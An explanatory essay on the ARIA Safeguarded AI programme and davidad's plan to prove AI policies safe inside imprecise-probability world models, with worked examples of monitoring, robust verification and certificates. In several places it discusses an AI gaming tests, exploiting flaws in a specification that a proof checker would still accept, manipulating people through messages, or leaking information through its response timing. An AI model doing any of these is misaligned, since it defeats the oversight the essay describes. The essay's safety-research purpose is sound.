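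ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems because, according to its programme page, AI had advanced so quickly that the programme could no longer assume high-risk models would stay out of public hands. Existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann makes cybersecurity the first application and keeps epidemics and electricity grids on a long list of possible later uses. Ammann suggests that the aim for scientific models may have to change from proving correctness to checking consistency. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement to use such safeguards is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

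The plan for patches has since become more concrete. The 2026 design stores models as structured objects instead of text, keeps abandoned branches as a record, and shows users which constraint a conflicting edit would break. Many AI agents could work on their own copies at once and merge the results later. Other planned tools would look for hidden assumptions and point people to the decisions that most need review. The lockdown example needs these functions, but the programme has not yet demonstrated them on a model of that kind.

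By November 2026, ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project on learning theory and several other theory projects as closed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The November 2025 decision looks reasonable for writing code, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 support it. Those results do not cover the harder judgements in the lockdown example, such as whether a range is wide enough or whether two subjects share an unknown. Cybersecurity will not test these judgements much either, because code largely determines what a program will do, and no document does the same for a city's response to a lockdown. The cancelled round would have been a better test of them.

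### A decentralised alternative

The *Gaia Network*, a 2023 proposal, accepts much of Dalrymple's plan but questions whether one central project could build the model. It proposes something more like the web, where anyone could publish a model of a farm, a company or a power station, and rival models of the same thing could coexist. Users would choose whichever model predicted best for them. Each model would also guide decisions about the system it describes, so mistakes would show up quickly.

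The network would start with ordinary Bayesian models, because software for them already exists and work could begin without waiting for a new modelling language. The designers accept that infra-Bayesian models might be better for combining risks and would adopt them once the tools were ready. Their prototype dates from early 2023, when the company Digital Gaia used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge, papers and field reports into a probabilistic program about farmland. The program combined farmers' own data with satellite data to estimate the health of particular plots, including some in Colombia. The company lacked the money to turn the prototype into a finished product, and the prototype left out the network's planned economic system and its models of whom to trust.

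One commenter asked for an example of what the network would add to separate tools, because they could not think of one. A designer replied that joining would have little or no benefit while the network was small, and suggested building useful applications first and connecting them later. Another designer answered that farmers in the pilot had benefited from the start, because they could show donors and buyers of carbon credits how the system had reached its estimates.

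The proposal's argument for accuracy is that good predictions attract users, whose data then improve the predictions. This should work for soil and crops, where evidence arrives every season. It would help less with the rival lockdown models, because both experts' models make the same daily predictions about demand before the first lockdown, so competition gives no reason to prefer either. After several mild lockdowns, users might abandon the second expert's model, even though it is the only one that includes the risk of a surplus. A safety proof would require the network to keep that model until someone had good grounds to rule it out.

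## Checking the model against the world

A good forecasting record cannot show which of the two lockdown models is safe to use. A safety proof depends on the real probabilities lying inside the set the model allows.

Suppose a hospital's backup generator fails to start on 12% of attempts in ordinary weather and 40% in freezing weather, and one day in a hundred is freezing. A model that gives 12% for every day is right on 99 days out of 100, but a proof that uses it will be wrong about freezing days. A model that gives a range of 10% to 50% forecasts poorly, but its range contains the true failure rate every day. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer a world model's safety.

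### What it means for a set to contain reality

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution of outcomes in every case. For an environment that responds to actions, Appel and Kosoy require this after every possible history and for every action. This is demanding because a new policy can create situations that don't appear in data collected under past policies, and the model has to be right about those too.

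A model can be correct without being exact. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is correct whether the temperature is 10 or 49. Ammann wants the model to be a "sound overapproximation", which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The set of all distributions trivially meets this condition but supports no useful guarantee, and a set that is wider than necessary makes it harder to find a policy that passes.

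A commenter on davidad's plan hoped, more modestly, that the set would contain something "pretty close to reality". How close it must be depends on how long the policy runs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model, it will meet it in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least

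(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, this is 98% for a week but only 42% for a year. A cruder model may therefore be good enough for short deployments, with a new check before each renewal.

### Surprising trajectories and hidden assumptions

The first check is the 2022 plan's search for surprising trajectories (sequences of events), which needs no new data. Ammann suggests having the AI predict how much each trajectory would surprise a person and show the most surprising ones first.

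In the generator model, such a search might produce a generator that runs for a month on one tank of fuel, because nobody had connected running time to fuel use. The search can uncover two kinds of mistake this way. If the model also allows the generator to run out of fuel, the impossible case only makes proofs harder. If the model allows only the month-long run, it excludes what really happens, and a proof that the lights stay on would be false.

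Inspecting a model's trajectories is much less likely to uncover a missing danger than an event that looks odd. If the model has no way for water to get into the fuel, its trajectories all show clean fuel, and none of them looks odd. Finding that omission requires starting with real accidents and checking whether the model allows them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related test for machine-learned models, which is checking whether they give enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Both tests are limited to what someone has already recorded.

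Experts can also be surprised by things that really happen. Kolly and Segerie give the example of share prices. A standard model of them has to allow for a crash that nobody can assign a probability to, and an expert who removed every surprising crash from the model would make it false.

Reviewers can also audit the assumptions directly. The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis includes a plan to show them edge cases and counterexamples, because people will still have to trust the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs. Audits are good at finding claims applied outside their proper range. For example, if the generator's failure rate comes from tests in mild weather, an engineer can ask whether it also holds in frost.

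Independence is another assumption to look for. Suppose the hospital has two generators, each of which fails to start at most 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at most 4% of the time. If they share a fuel tank, both could fail 20% of the time. Testing each generator separately would give results that fit the 20% limit in either case. In an audit, a reviewer who knows about the tank will notice a false assumption of independence, but no reviewer will notice a mistake that the whole field shares.

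### Testing a range with data

Suppose the model puts the chance that one generator fails to start between 0.1 and 0.2 on every attempt, and engineers record 260 failures in 1,000 attempts. At the upper limit, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 12.6.

The count is 60 above that, or about 4.7 standard deviations. Under the model, the chance of so many failures is at most about 3 in a million, so the engineers should reject the model. This holds even though the model lets the probability of failure vary between attempts. The probability never exceeds 0.2, so a count this high is at most as likely as it would be at a constant 0.2.

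Small errors are harder to detect. With 1,000 attempts, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the upper limit only if there are about 222 or more failures. If the true chance of failure were 0.21, the engineers would miss the error about four times in five.

An average can also hide a large error. If the generator fails on 30% of winter attempts and 5% of summer ones, with 500 attempts in each season, the expected total is 175 failures, which is well inside the model's range even though the model is wrong in both seasons. To detect the error, someone has to think of separating the seasons. Winter alone would then show about 150 failures where the model allows an average of at most 100, a difference of 5.6 standard deviations.

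Checking a model's predictions about rare disasters takes far more data. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean record. Over three million miles, that chance would fall to 5%. The inference also assumes that the roads stay the same, and they note that people might drive more aggressively around such cars after getting used to them.

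### Why data inside the range do not narrow it

Suppose the engineers record 150 failures in 1,000 attempts. If the chance of failure is constant, ordinary statistics narrow it to roughly 0.13 to 0.17. But the model doesn't include that assumption. A chance of 0.1 on half the attempts and 0.2 on the other half would also give 150 expected failures. Nothing in the model connects the chance on one attempt to the chance on another, so it still allows any chance from 0.1 to 0.2 on the next attempt, whatever happened on the first 1,000.

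To narrow the range with data, the modeller has to assume such a connection, for example that the chance is constant or depends only on the temperature. The safety proof then depends on that assumption too.

A learning agent can instead keep the narrow range as a second hypothesis alongside the wide one, as in the bandit with ranges, and drop it if observations contradict it. If a safety proof relies on the narrow range, those observations come too late, because developers have already deployed the policy.

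### Tests for learned credal sets

Most of the statistical literature deals with credal sets that a machine-learning system produces, for instance by taking the forecasts of several classifiers and all their weighted averages. These sets are usually hard to check because each case happens only once. A patient turns out to have a disease or not, and that single outcome is little evidence of whether the true probability was in the set.

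Jürgens and colleagues therefore test a weaker property, calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given a 30% chance, the event happens 30% of the time. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to choose, for each case, the weighted average of the classifiers' forecasts that fits best.
2. Measure the calibration error of these averages on fresh data.
3. Simulate outcomes many times as if the averages were exactly right, to see how much error chance alone produces.
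4. Reject the credal set if the real error is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

Because the weights can differ from case to case, the test can accept a set in which one classifier is better for some cases and another is better for the rest. In simulations with two possible outcomes, 400 cases and known true probabilities, the test's false alarm rate was close to the intended rate. With most measures of calibration error, the test also detected when the true distribution was just outside the set. On real image classifiers, the result depended heavily on the choice of measure.

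If a set fails this test, the true distribution is almost certainly outside it. Passing is much weaker evidence that the set contains the true distribution. For example, a model might put the generator's failure rate between 14% and 16% all year, when the true rate is 25% in winter and 5% in summer. A constant forecast of 15% is calibrated over the year, so the set passes even though it never contains the true rate.

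When the same case has many outcomes, researchers can directly test whether a model's set of probability distributions contains the true one. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses images that many people have labelled, where the share of people who choose each label approximates the true distribution. The methods whose sets contained this distribution more often also produced larger sets. Conditions on a power grid never repeat exactly, so this test works for components that engineers can try repeatedly but not for the grid as a whole.

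Researchers can also use data to choose the size of a set. In *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025), the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of a small model's forecast, and a calibration phase uses a larger model to set that distance. This corrects the small model's errors except those the larger model shares. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) covers sets that may not contain the truth. Its guarantee requires calibration cases with known outcome distributions and future cases that are statistically similar to them. A policy that changes how people behave can violate the second requirement.

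### Monitoring after deployment

Ammann's thesis also includes plans for monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs. Engineers who repeated a 5% test every day would eventually reject a true model. A test based on betting can avoid this problem. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) describes a game in which Forecaster announces a range for a probability, and Sceptic tries to get rich from bets that should not be profitable if the range is right.

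For the generator, Sceptic starts with $1 and multiplies this capital by 1.25 after each failure and by 0.9375 after each success. If the chance of failure is 0.2, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1,

and if the chance is lower, Sceptic loses on average. Under a true model, the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. After 260 failures in 1,000 attempts, the capital would be about $28,500. If the true failure rate is 26%, the capital typically reaches $20 after about 290 attempts.

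*Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) develops tests of this kind, which remain valid whenever someone stops testing. The appendix's test for a range consists of a separate bet against each value, and it rejects the range only when all the bets have succeeded. This suits a probability that stays fixed somewhere in the range. If the probability can vary within the range, a bettor who anticipated the changes could beat every fixed value even though the model was true, so betting only against the upper limit is safer.

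Monitoring can find errors that nobody looked for in advance, provided they affect something the sensors measure. For example, engineers trained Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where three imaginary springs represented the contact between the rubber and the ball. Nobody has proved how accurate this approximation is. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real shots depart from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

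The monitor's main weakness is its delay in raising the alarm. At a failure rate of 26%, the generator would fail about 75 times before the alarm. At 21%, even the best choice of bets would need around 10,000 attempts. This delay might be acceptable for routine tests but not for blackouts, and no monitor can warn of a disaster that has no earlier sign.

The backup also has to be safe after the model has failed. In the self-driving car example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the backup system therefore has fewer safety requirements and a model with weaker assumptions. The safety guarantee applies only if the main model is true, and the monitor checks that condition. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach who supported monitoring, thought it would be pointless if developers really had one.

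### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

These checks are easiest for a model of a generator and hardest for a model of a society. davidad's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that developers could train an infra-Bayesian world model that covers enough of the critical processes, accurately enough, to get humanity through the period of greatest danger from AI. A group of people would also have to understand the whole model as well as scientists now understand science. Kolly and Segerie add that running the model must take little enough compute for developers to train a policy on it.

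Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | By testing the AI system itself |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read | By comparing its predictions with data |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | By seeing whether it gives weight to scientists' own models |
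| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | By reading the assumptions |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | By checking the proof |
| 5 | None, because the policy must be safe in every possible world | No check is needed |

davidad's hypothesis calls for at least level 3. Level 5 is realistic for requirements about a program's own output, such as never sending a signal above a certain voltage. It is hopeless for a requirement about hospital deaths, because in some possible worlds everyone dies whatever the policy does. One system can mix levels, with stronger models of its machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

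The best argument for the hypothesis is that the model can leave out most of the world. An engineer doesn't need to model the climate to show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength. Kolly and Segerie argue that the model would not need a unified theory of physics, because a policy that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, would fail the safety check anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the policy to be safe for all of them. Such a list is easier to read than a model that predicts each person accurately, which would itself amount to a general AI.

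In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data on the starting state of the world. Ammann replies that a model made of ranges needs neither. This is correct in principle, but the ranges still have to be narrow enough to prove something. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible".

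An exchange in the comments under Ammann's reply shows how restrictive a sound range can be. One commenter asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate people. Each use of the AI would reveal one bit, and people would stop using it once they reached the limit. Nobody knows what the limit should be, and the AI could leak more information through the time it takes to answer. The assumption is easy to state and might be true, but keeping to the limit would rule out almost everything people now use AI for.

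Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But the AI's own model might be a neural network that no one can read, and the hypothesis requires one that people understand. Their other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds answers that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that researchers would do better to list the threats that worry them and study those directly.

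How much of the world a model must cover depends on the safety claim. To bound the chance that a hospital loses power for more than a minute, a model must include the generator, its fuel, the grid and the weather. To bound the number of deaths that a policy might cause over ten years, it would also have to include medicine, the economy and politics, since the policy could cause deaths through any of them. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that a reliable AI system needs stable models of the physical, social and mental worlds, written in symbols so that people can prove things about them. The hypothesis is believable for claims like the one about the hospital, but it has not been demonstrated for claims like the one about the policy, which davidad's plan needs. Kolly and Segerie could not say how much of human civilisation the model would have to include.

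### Factors nobody thought of

Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. It helps with known unknowns, for which a modeller can give a range of probabilities but not a single value. If nobody considered that floodwater could reach the generator after it starts, widening the probability range for the generator failing to start does not account for that possibility.

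Two precautions reduce the problem. The specification can require the system to stay in conditions where scientists know their theories are accurate, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for models based on physics. This only works for unfamiliar conditions that the model can describe. The modeller can also reserve a small probability that anything at all could happen. If the reserve is 1% a year, no proof can show that the risk of disaster is below 1% a year. The modeller has to justify that figure, perhaps from how often similar models have failed, but that record may not apply to a new kind of policy.

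davidad expected that if one of the plan's hypotheses were false, developers would find out before deployment, making the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible if the model turns out to be too large, too slow or too vague, because the developers would never obtain a proof. It is much less plausible if the model lacks an important factor. Such a model could pass an audit and fit all the data from a period when the factor played no part, and the proof would then go through. The first sign of trouble would come after deployment.

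## Proving a policy safe in every world the model allows

Once people accept a model, they can use it to decide whether an AI system may act. In Dalrymple's plan, people first write a specification, a formal statement that usually limits the probability of harm. An AI system that nobody has to trust then searches for a policy that meets the limit and a certificate, which is evidence that it does. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. If the check succeeds, the limit holds in every world the model allows, no matter how the AI found the policy.

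Dalrymple calls this workflow a gatekeeper and contrasts it with testing. Testers can ask an AI system only a finite number of questions, and a user may later find a dangerous one they missed. A proof can cover infinitely many starting conditions.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The first version of Dalrymple's thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), gives an example of a specification. In words, it is

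P(someone is harmed if the AI controller acts, and the same person is not harmed if it does nothing) < 1/10,000.

The original formula averages over ω, where each ω is one way of settling everything the model leaves open. For each ω, the software runs the world model twice, once with the controller and once with "DoNothing" in its place, and compares what happens to each person.

This comparison leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. A hospital where one patient in 100 falls each day could never meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on all falls. But the specification also forbids most trade-offs. Suppose power cuts harm a patient on 10 days in 10,000, and a controller prevents the harm on 5 of those days but harms someone on 2 days that would have been free of harm. Days with harm drop from 10 to 7, yet the controller fails because it caused new harm on 2 days in 10,000.

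The choice of baseline matters too. If the AI runs a power grid and the baseline is that nobody runs it, almost everyone suffers a blackout in the baseline. A controller that harmed all the same people would then pass, so the developers would need to use the present human operators as the baseline. A controller that never acts also passes, so developers also need to require that the policy get its task done.

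Whether the controller meets the limit also depends on how the model links falls with the controller to falls without it, which no data can show. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of falling whether or not the controller acts. If the same wet floor causes the fall in both runs, the controller never causes a fall that would not have happened anyway. If the model draws the two falls independently, the probability of a fall with the controller and none without it is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the limit. Both versions predict the same number of falls, and nobody can observe the same day with and without the controller. Reviewers have to choose between the versions by examining the causes in the model.

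A model with Knightian uncertainty gives no single average to compare with the limit, so the limit has to hold for every distribution in the credal set. The later version of the thesis therefore adds "adversarial minimisation" to the operations that a specification language needs. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps the comparison with doing nothing.

### A robot with two speeds

Suppose a robot carries medicine through a hospital in 100 steps and can take each step slowly or fast. If it hits someone, the trip ends in failure. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of failure. If the chance of failure is *p* on every step, the chance over the whole trip is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

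| Action | Chance of failure per step | Best case over 100 steps | Worst case over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Fast | 0.001 to 0.004 | 9.5% | 33% |

Only the slow policy passes. Mixing the speeds doesn't help, because even one fast step among 99 slow ones raises the worst case to 5.2%.

Suppose a reviewer decides that the evidence about slow steps is thin and raises the upper limit on their chance of failure to 0.001 a step. The worst case for the slow policy becomes 9.5%, and no policy passes. The true chance of failure might still be 0.0002 a step, or about 2% for the trip, but nobody could prove that from this model. The developers could limit trips to 51 steps, accept a higher risk or look for evidence that supports a narrower range. The original proof had a very small margin, since it would have failed with any upper limit above about 0.000513.

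Widening the set of possible worlds makes it more likely to include the real one, but also makes it harder to prove a useful policy safe. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, a children's board game with about 22,500 states. The players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. If the chance of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, the highest probability of winning that any strategy can guarantee falls to 0.432. A strategy can therefore be proved to win at least half the time if the die is fair, but no strategy can if the die might be slightly unfair.

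### What the trusted program checks

For the slow policy, the AI could submit a very short certificate: with *n* steps left, the risk is at most 0.0005*n*. With no steps left, the risk is 0, as claimed. With *n* steps left, the robot either fails now or goes on with *n* − 1 steps left, so the checker has to confirm that

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.0005(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.0005*n*

for every *p* in the range. The left side is largest at *p* = 0.0005, and the inequality holds there. A hundred such comparisons prove that the risk of the whole trip is at most 5%. The exact worst case is 4.9%, but a certificate only has to be good enough for the specification. If the AI attached the same claim to the fast policy, the check would fail at *n* = 1, because 0.004 is more than 0.0005.

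Certificates for continuous systems often work in a similar way. A supermartingale certificate, for example, gives each state a number that never rises on average as the system runs, which limits the chance of ever reaching a state where the number is high. Ammann's thesis suggests training neural networks to supply these numbers where nobody could write them by hand. Finding the network may take a huge amount of computation, but checking it should take far less.

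In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. He is right about the checker, but the AI can still look for policies that exploit a mistake in the specification or the model, and the checker will accept them.

In 2024 Dalrymple broadened the programme to include methods that fall short of proof. These methods must search for the worst case, and their estimates are certain to become correct only as the amount of computation grows without limit. An estimate may therefore still be wrong when the developers stop computing.

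Another variant checks actions as the system runs instead of verifying every situation in advance. Before each action, a fast verifier tries to prove that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The previous step's proof already showed that the backup can recover, so the guarantee carries over from each step to the next.

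### Robust value iteration

The robot's model is a small robust Markov decision process, with a credal set for each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a process as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary called nature picks probabilities from the set. Nature has the role that Diffractor and Vanessa gave to Murphy.

Robust value iteration solves this game by working backwards from the end. Let V₀(*s*) be 1 if state *s* is a failure and 0 otherwise. For a failure state, the value stays at 1. For any other state with *n* steps left,

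Vₙ(*s*) = the minimum over actions *a* of the maximum over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) Vₙ₋₁(*s*′).

Here *P*(*s*, *a*) is the set of distributions that the model allows after action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. With one step left, the robot goes slowly because the worst case is 0.0005 for going slowly and 0.004 for going fast. With two steps left, its worst case is 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.0005, or just under 0.001. After 100 rounds, the calculation gives a worst case of 4.9% without examining the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of slow and fast steps. For tasks without a fixed end, repeated rounds converge to a stable set of values, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains.

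The calculation finds the worst distribution separately at each state. This gives the true worst case only if the distribution chosen at one state does not restrict which distributions can be chosen at the others. Epstein and Schneider called this property rectangularity in their work on updating.

Suppose a different robot crosses a dark storeroom and then a bright lobby, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of its camera. A more sensitive camera makes the storeroom safer and the lobby more dangerous. The chance of failure is 1% + *x* in the storeroom and 4% − *x* in the lobby, where *x* is between 0 and 3%. Since one camera sees both rooms, the risk of the trip is never more than

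1 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 4.96%.

Robust value iteration would use 4% for both rooms, as though the robot changed cameras on the way, and give 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. The trip meets a 5% limit, but this method cannot prove it. As in the lockdown model, treating one shared unknown as two separate ones overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how rectangularity lets researchers adapt the fast algorithms for ordinary decision processes. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) compares degrees of independence in nature's choices. If nature chooses separately for every state and action, some deterministic policy is optimal, and software can evaluate a given policy in polynomial time. If nature's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, the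 result is less pessimistic, but the best policy may have to randomise and the problem becomes harder.

The interval model of the board game is pessimistic in the same way. It lets the die's bias change with the state of the game, whereas a real die's bias is fixed, so the guarantee for a single unfair die could be higher than 0.432. The Storm software can also represent one unknown bias that stays the same throughout, but Volk and colleagues report that the exact formula for the winning probability is already very large in a version of the game with only 90 states.

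### What current tools can verify

PRISM and Storm, two long-established model checkers, implement robust value iteration. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) approximates continuous systems with finite models that have probability ranges. This kind of approximation makes the tools usable for some physical control problems, although a fine approximation can require very many states.

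The best evidence about certificates concerns ordinary decision processes with exact probabilities. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues added certificates to Storm and built a separate checker, which they proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems.

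| Number of states | Producing the certificate | Checking it with the verified program |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 100,000 | usually under a minute | a few seconds |
| up to about 1 million | sometimes beyond the 15-minute limit | usually under 30 seconds |
| over 10 million | usually beyond the 15-minute limit | no typical time reported |

Storm also checks each certificate itself. These checks showed that standard calculations with rounded numbers had produced many invalid certificates, and checking certificates during development helped expose bugs in the new code. But Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the software that builds the decision process from a higher-level description, so a mistake there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

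Stochastic games, which are closely related to robust decision processes, were left for future work. The robot's certificate shows how the idea extends to sets of probabilities, since the checker only has to test each inequality at its worst allowed probability. This is easy for ranges but harder for sets with many linked unknowns.

Ten million states are too few to cover even 24 components that each either work or don't, since these have 16.8 million combinations. A regional power grid has far more than 24 components. Using the model's structure to shrink it can help a lot. Storm can store the board game's 45,000 transitions as a diagram with 946 nodes, and merging equivalent states removes 95% of the states, but a model of a grid and an epidemic may not compress as well.

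The difficulty of verification also depends on the property being checked. According to *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), software can check a decision process with probability ranges in polynomial time if the property is written in PCTL, a language for statements such as "the chance of ever reaching a failure is below 5%". Properties written in LTL, which describes patterns over whole histories, are much harder to check. No algorithm can settle every case if the controller sees only part of the state, as most real controllers do.

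### The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis

In 2022 davidad conjectured that a formally verified model checker could become able to establish high-confidence bounds for trained policies in an infra-Bayesian world model, soon enough for developers to prefer this approach to their alternatives. He called this the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. AI systems would speed up the checker but could not affect the correctness of its results.

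Branch and bound can prove that a controller's risk never exceeds a limit. The software first calculates a crude upper bound on the risk across all conditions. If that bound exceeds the limit, the software splits the conditions into smaller groups and bounds the risk in each group separately. An AI can suggest where to split, and a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false bound.

Kolly and Segerie reported that neural network verification had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022. They noted that model checking for reinforcement learning agents was limited to simple environments, and they were uncertain whether it could scale within a few years. Their roadmap included an experiment in which a language model would learn to imitate the hand-written search rules in a tool such as Storm, then improve on them by being rewarded for fast solutions. One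 of the two later reported that this had not happened.

The reviewer who doubted the robot factory also rejected this hypothesis. To such doubts, davidad replies partly that people need to understand the world model but not the policy. The rules of Go, for example, are simple, even though the best play is beyond human understanding. A model checker also works with the entire neural network, whereas a human interpreter can work only with the parts people understand. A successful proof, davidad argues, rules out any behaviour the specification defines as dangerous, whether it would have come from deception or from an accident of training.

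A proof that a policy is safe in every allowed world would be valuable, but it may be too hard to find. To reduce the computation needed, davidad proposes a top-level policy that plans in coarse terms and hands detailed work to narrow policies with short time limits. The coarse model would then need ranges covering everything the narrow policies might do, and wide ranges can make a proof impossible. Ammann concedes in a thesis that an explicit proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and turns to trained certificates for this reason. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2022, which makes it more plausible that such a proof could be found, but even a better prover can't show that a policy is safe if it fails in one of the allowed worlds.

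### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

A safety proof also has to prove the right property. According to davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, there is a list of features of the world's future that people can understand and that would make human survival likely if a policy kept them all near zero. The hypothesis also holds that keeping them there is feasible with available technology.

Kolly and Segerie give davidad's example of protecting someone's hearing. This doesn't require a theory of music, because keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough. For the world as a whole, davidad hopes to define harm as crossing the boundary between a person or other system and its surroundings. This definition would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary, so the AI could not set out to cure it.

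One objection was that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so they might as well judge outcomes informally. davidad replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He pointed to the law, where increasingly exact definitions of forbidden acts have done much to reduce them. The formal property would only have to limit the worst outcomes and guarantee some minimum of good ones, not capture everything people value.

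The hearing example is persuasive because sound damages ears mainly through loudness. Nobody has a comparably short list of the ways a civilisation can fail, and each feature added to cover another disaster gives the policy one more condition to meet. It is also unclear how long the list must work. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad hoped to ensure safety for a few weeks until a better solution arrived, and warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet under the 2022 plan, the top-level policy might run for "some number of decades".

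### The robot factory

The reviewer's example is a factory, designed by a superhuman AI, that makes robots very efficiently. The reviewer considered a provably safe robot factory close to the minimum that would make AI systems useful. In the same comment, the reviewer asked how the approach would handle household robots or software that people run on their own computers.

How hard it is to prove a policy safe for the factory depends on the specification. If no machine may strike a worker with more than a certain force, the model has to include the building, the machines and a range of things workers might do. This looks like a much larger version of the hospital robot problem. If the robots must also never cause serious harm after they leave the factory, the model has to include every place they might go and everything their owners might ask of them.

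Dalrymple's programme documents suggest a partial answer. They list robots in human environments as a possible application, but tell applicants to choose problems where the science is settled and the difficulty is mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". They also don't require the approach to replace every use of AI. In Dalrymple's simplified model of competition between developers, countries could have reason to cooperate if safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI within 15 years. On this view, the approach could leave problems like the factory until later. But if the reviewer is right that almost every valuable use resembles the factory, safeguarded systems may not reach even 5%.

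### The missing small example

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic question about the 2022 plan. He restated the plan as a proof that a policy would, with high probability, put two strawberries identical down to their cells on a plate without any other large effect. The set of worlds has to be narrow enough for some workable policy to pass, but wide enough to include, for any trick a hostile AI might try, a world that exposes it. Soares thought most of the difficulty lay in finding such a set.

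He argued that if such sets exist, a much smaller example should exist too, ideally a toy problem in which every policy that passes is visibly doing some new and milder kind of optimisation. Soares reported that davidad agreed and said a demonstration was on his list.

The hospital robot might have a shortcut through a plant room that nobody has inspected, where the chance of an accident could be anything from 0 to 50%. A policy that uses the shortcut might be safe in the real world, but it fails the specification because the model allows a world where the shortcut is dangerous. The policy would have passed if the modeller had treated the plant room as an ordinary corridor instead of marking it as unknown. Policies that pass aren't necessarily mild, and a planner could still choose the most extreme of them.

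In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The demonstration would test whether AI systems can find large proofs that a trusted program accepts. It would not answer Soares's question, because proving a firewall correct does not require a set of worlds wide enough to include human behavior.
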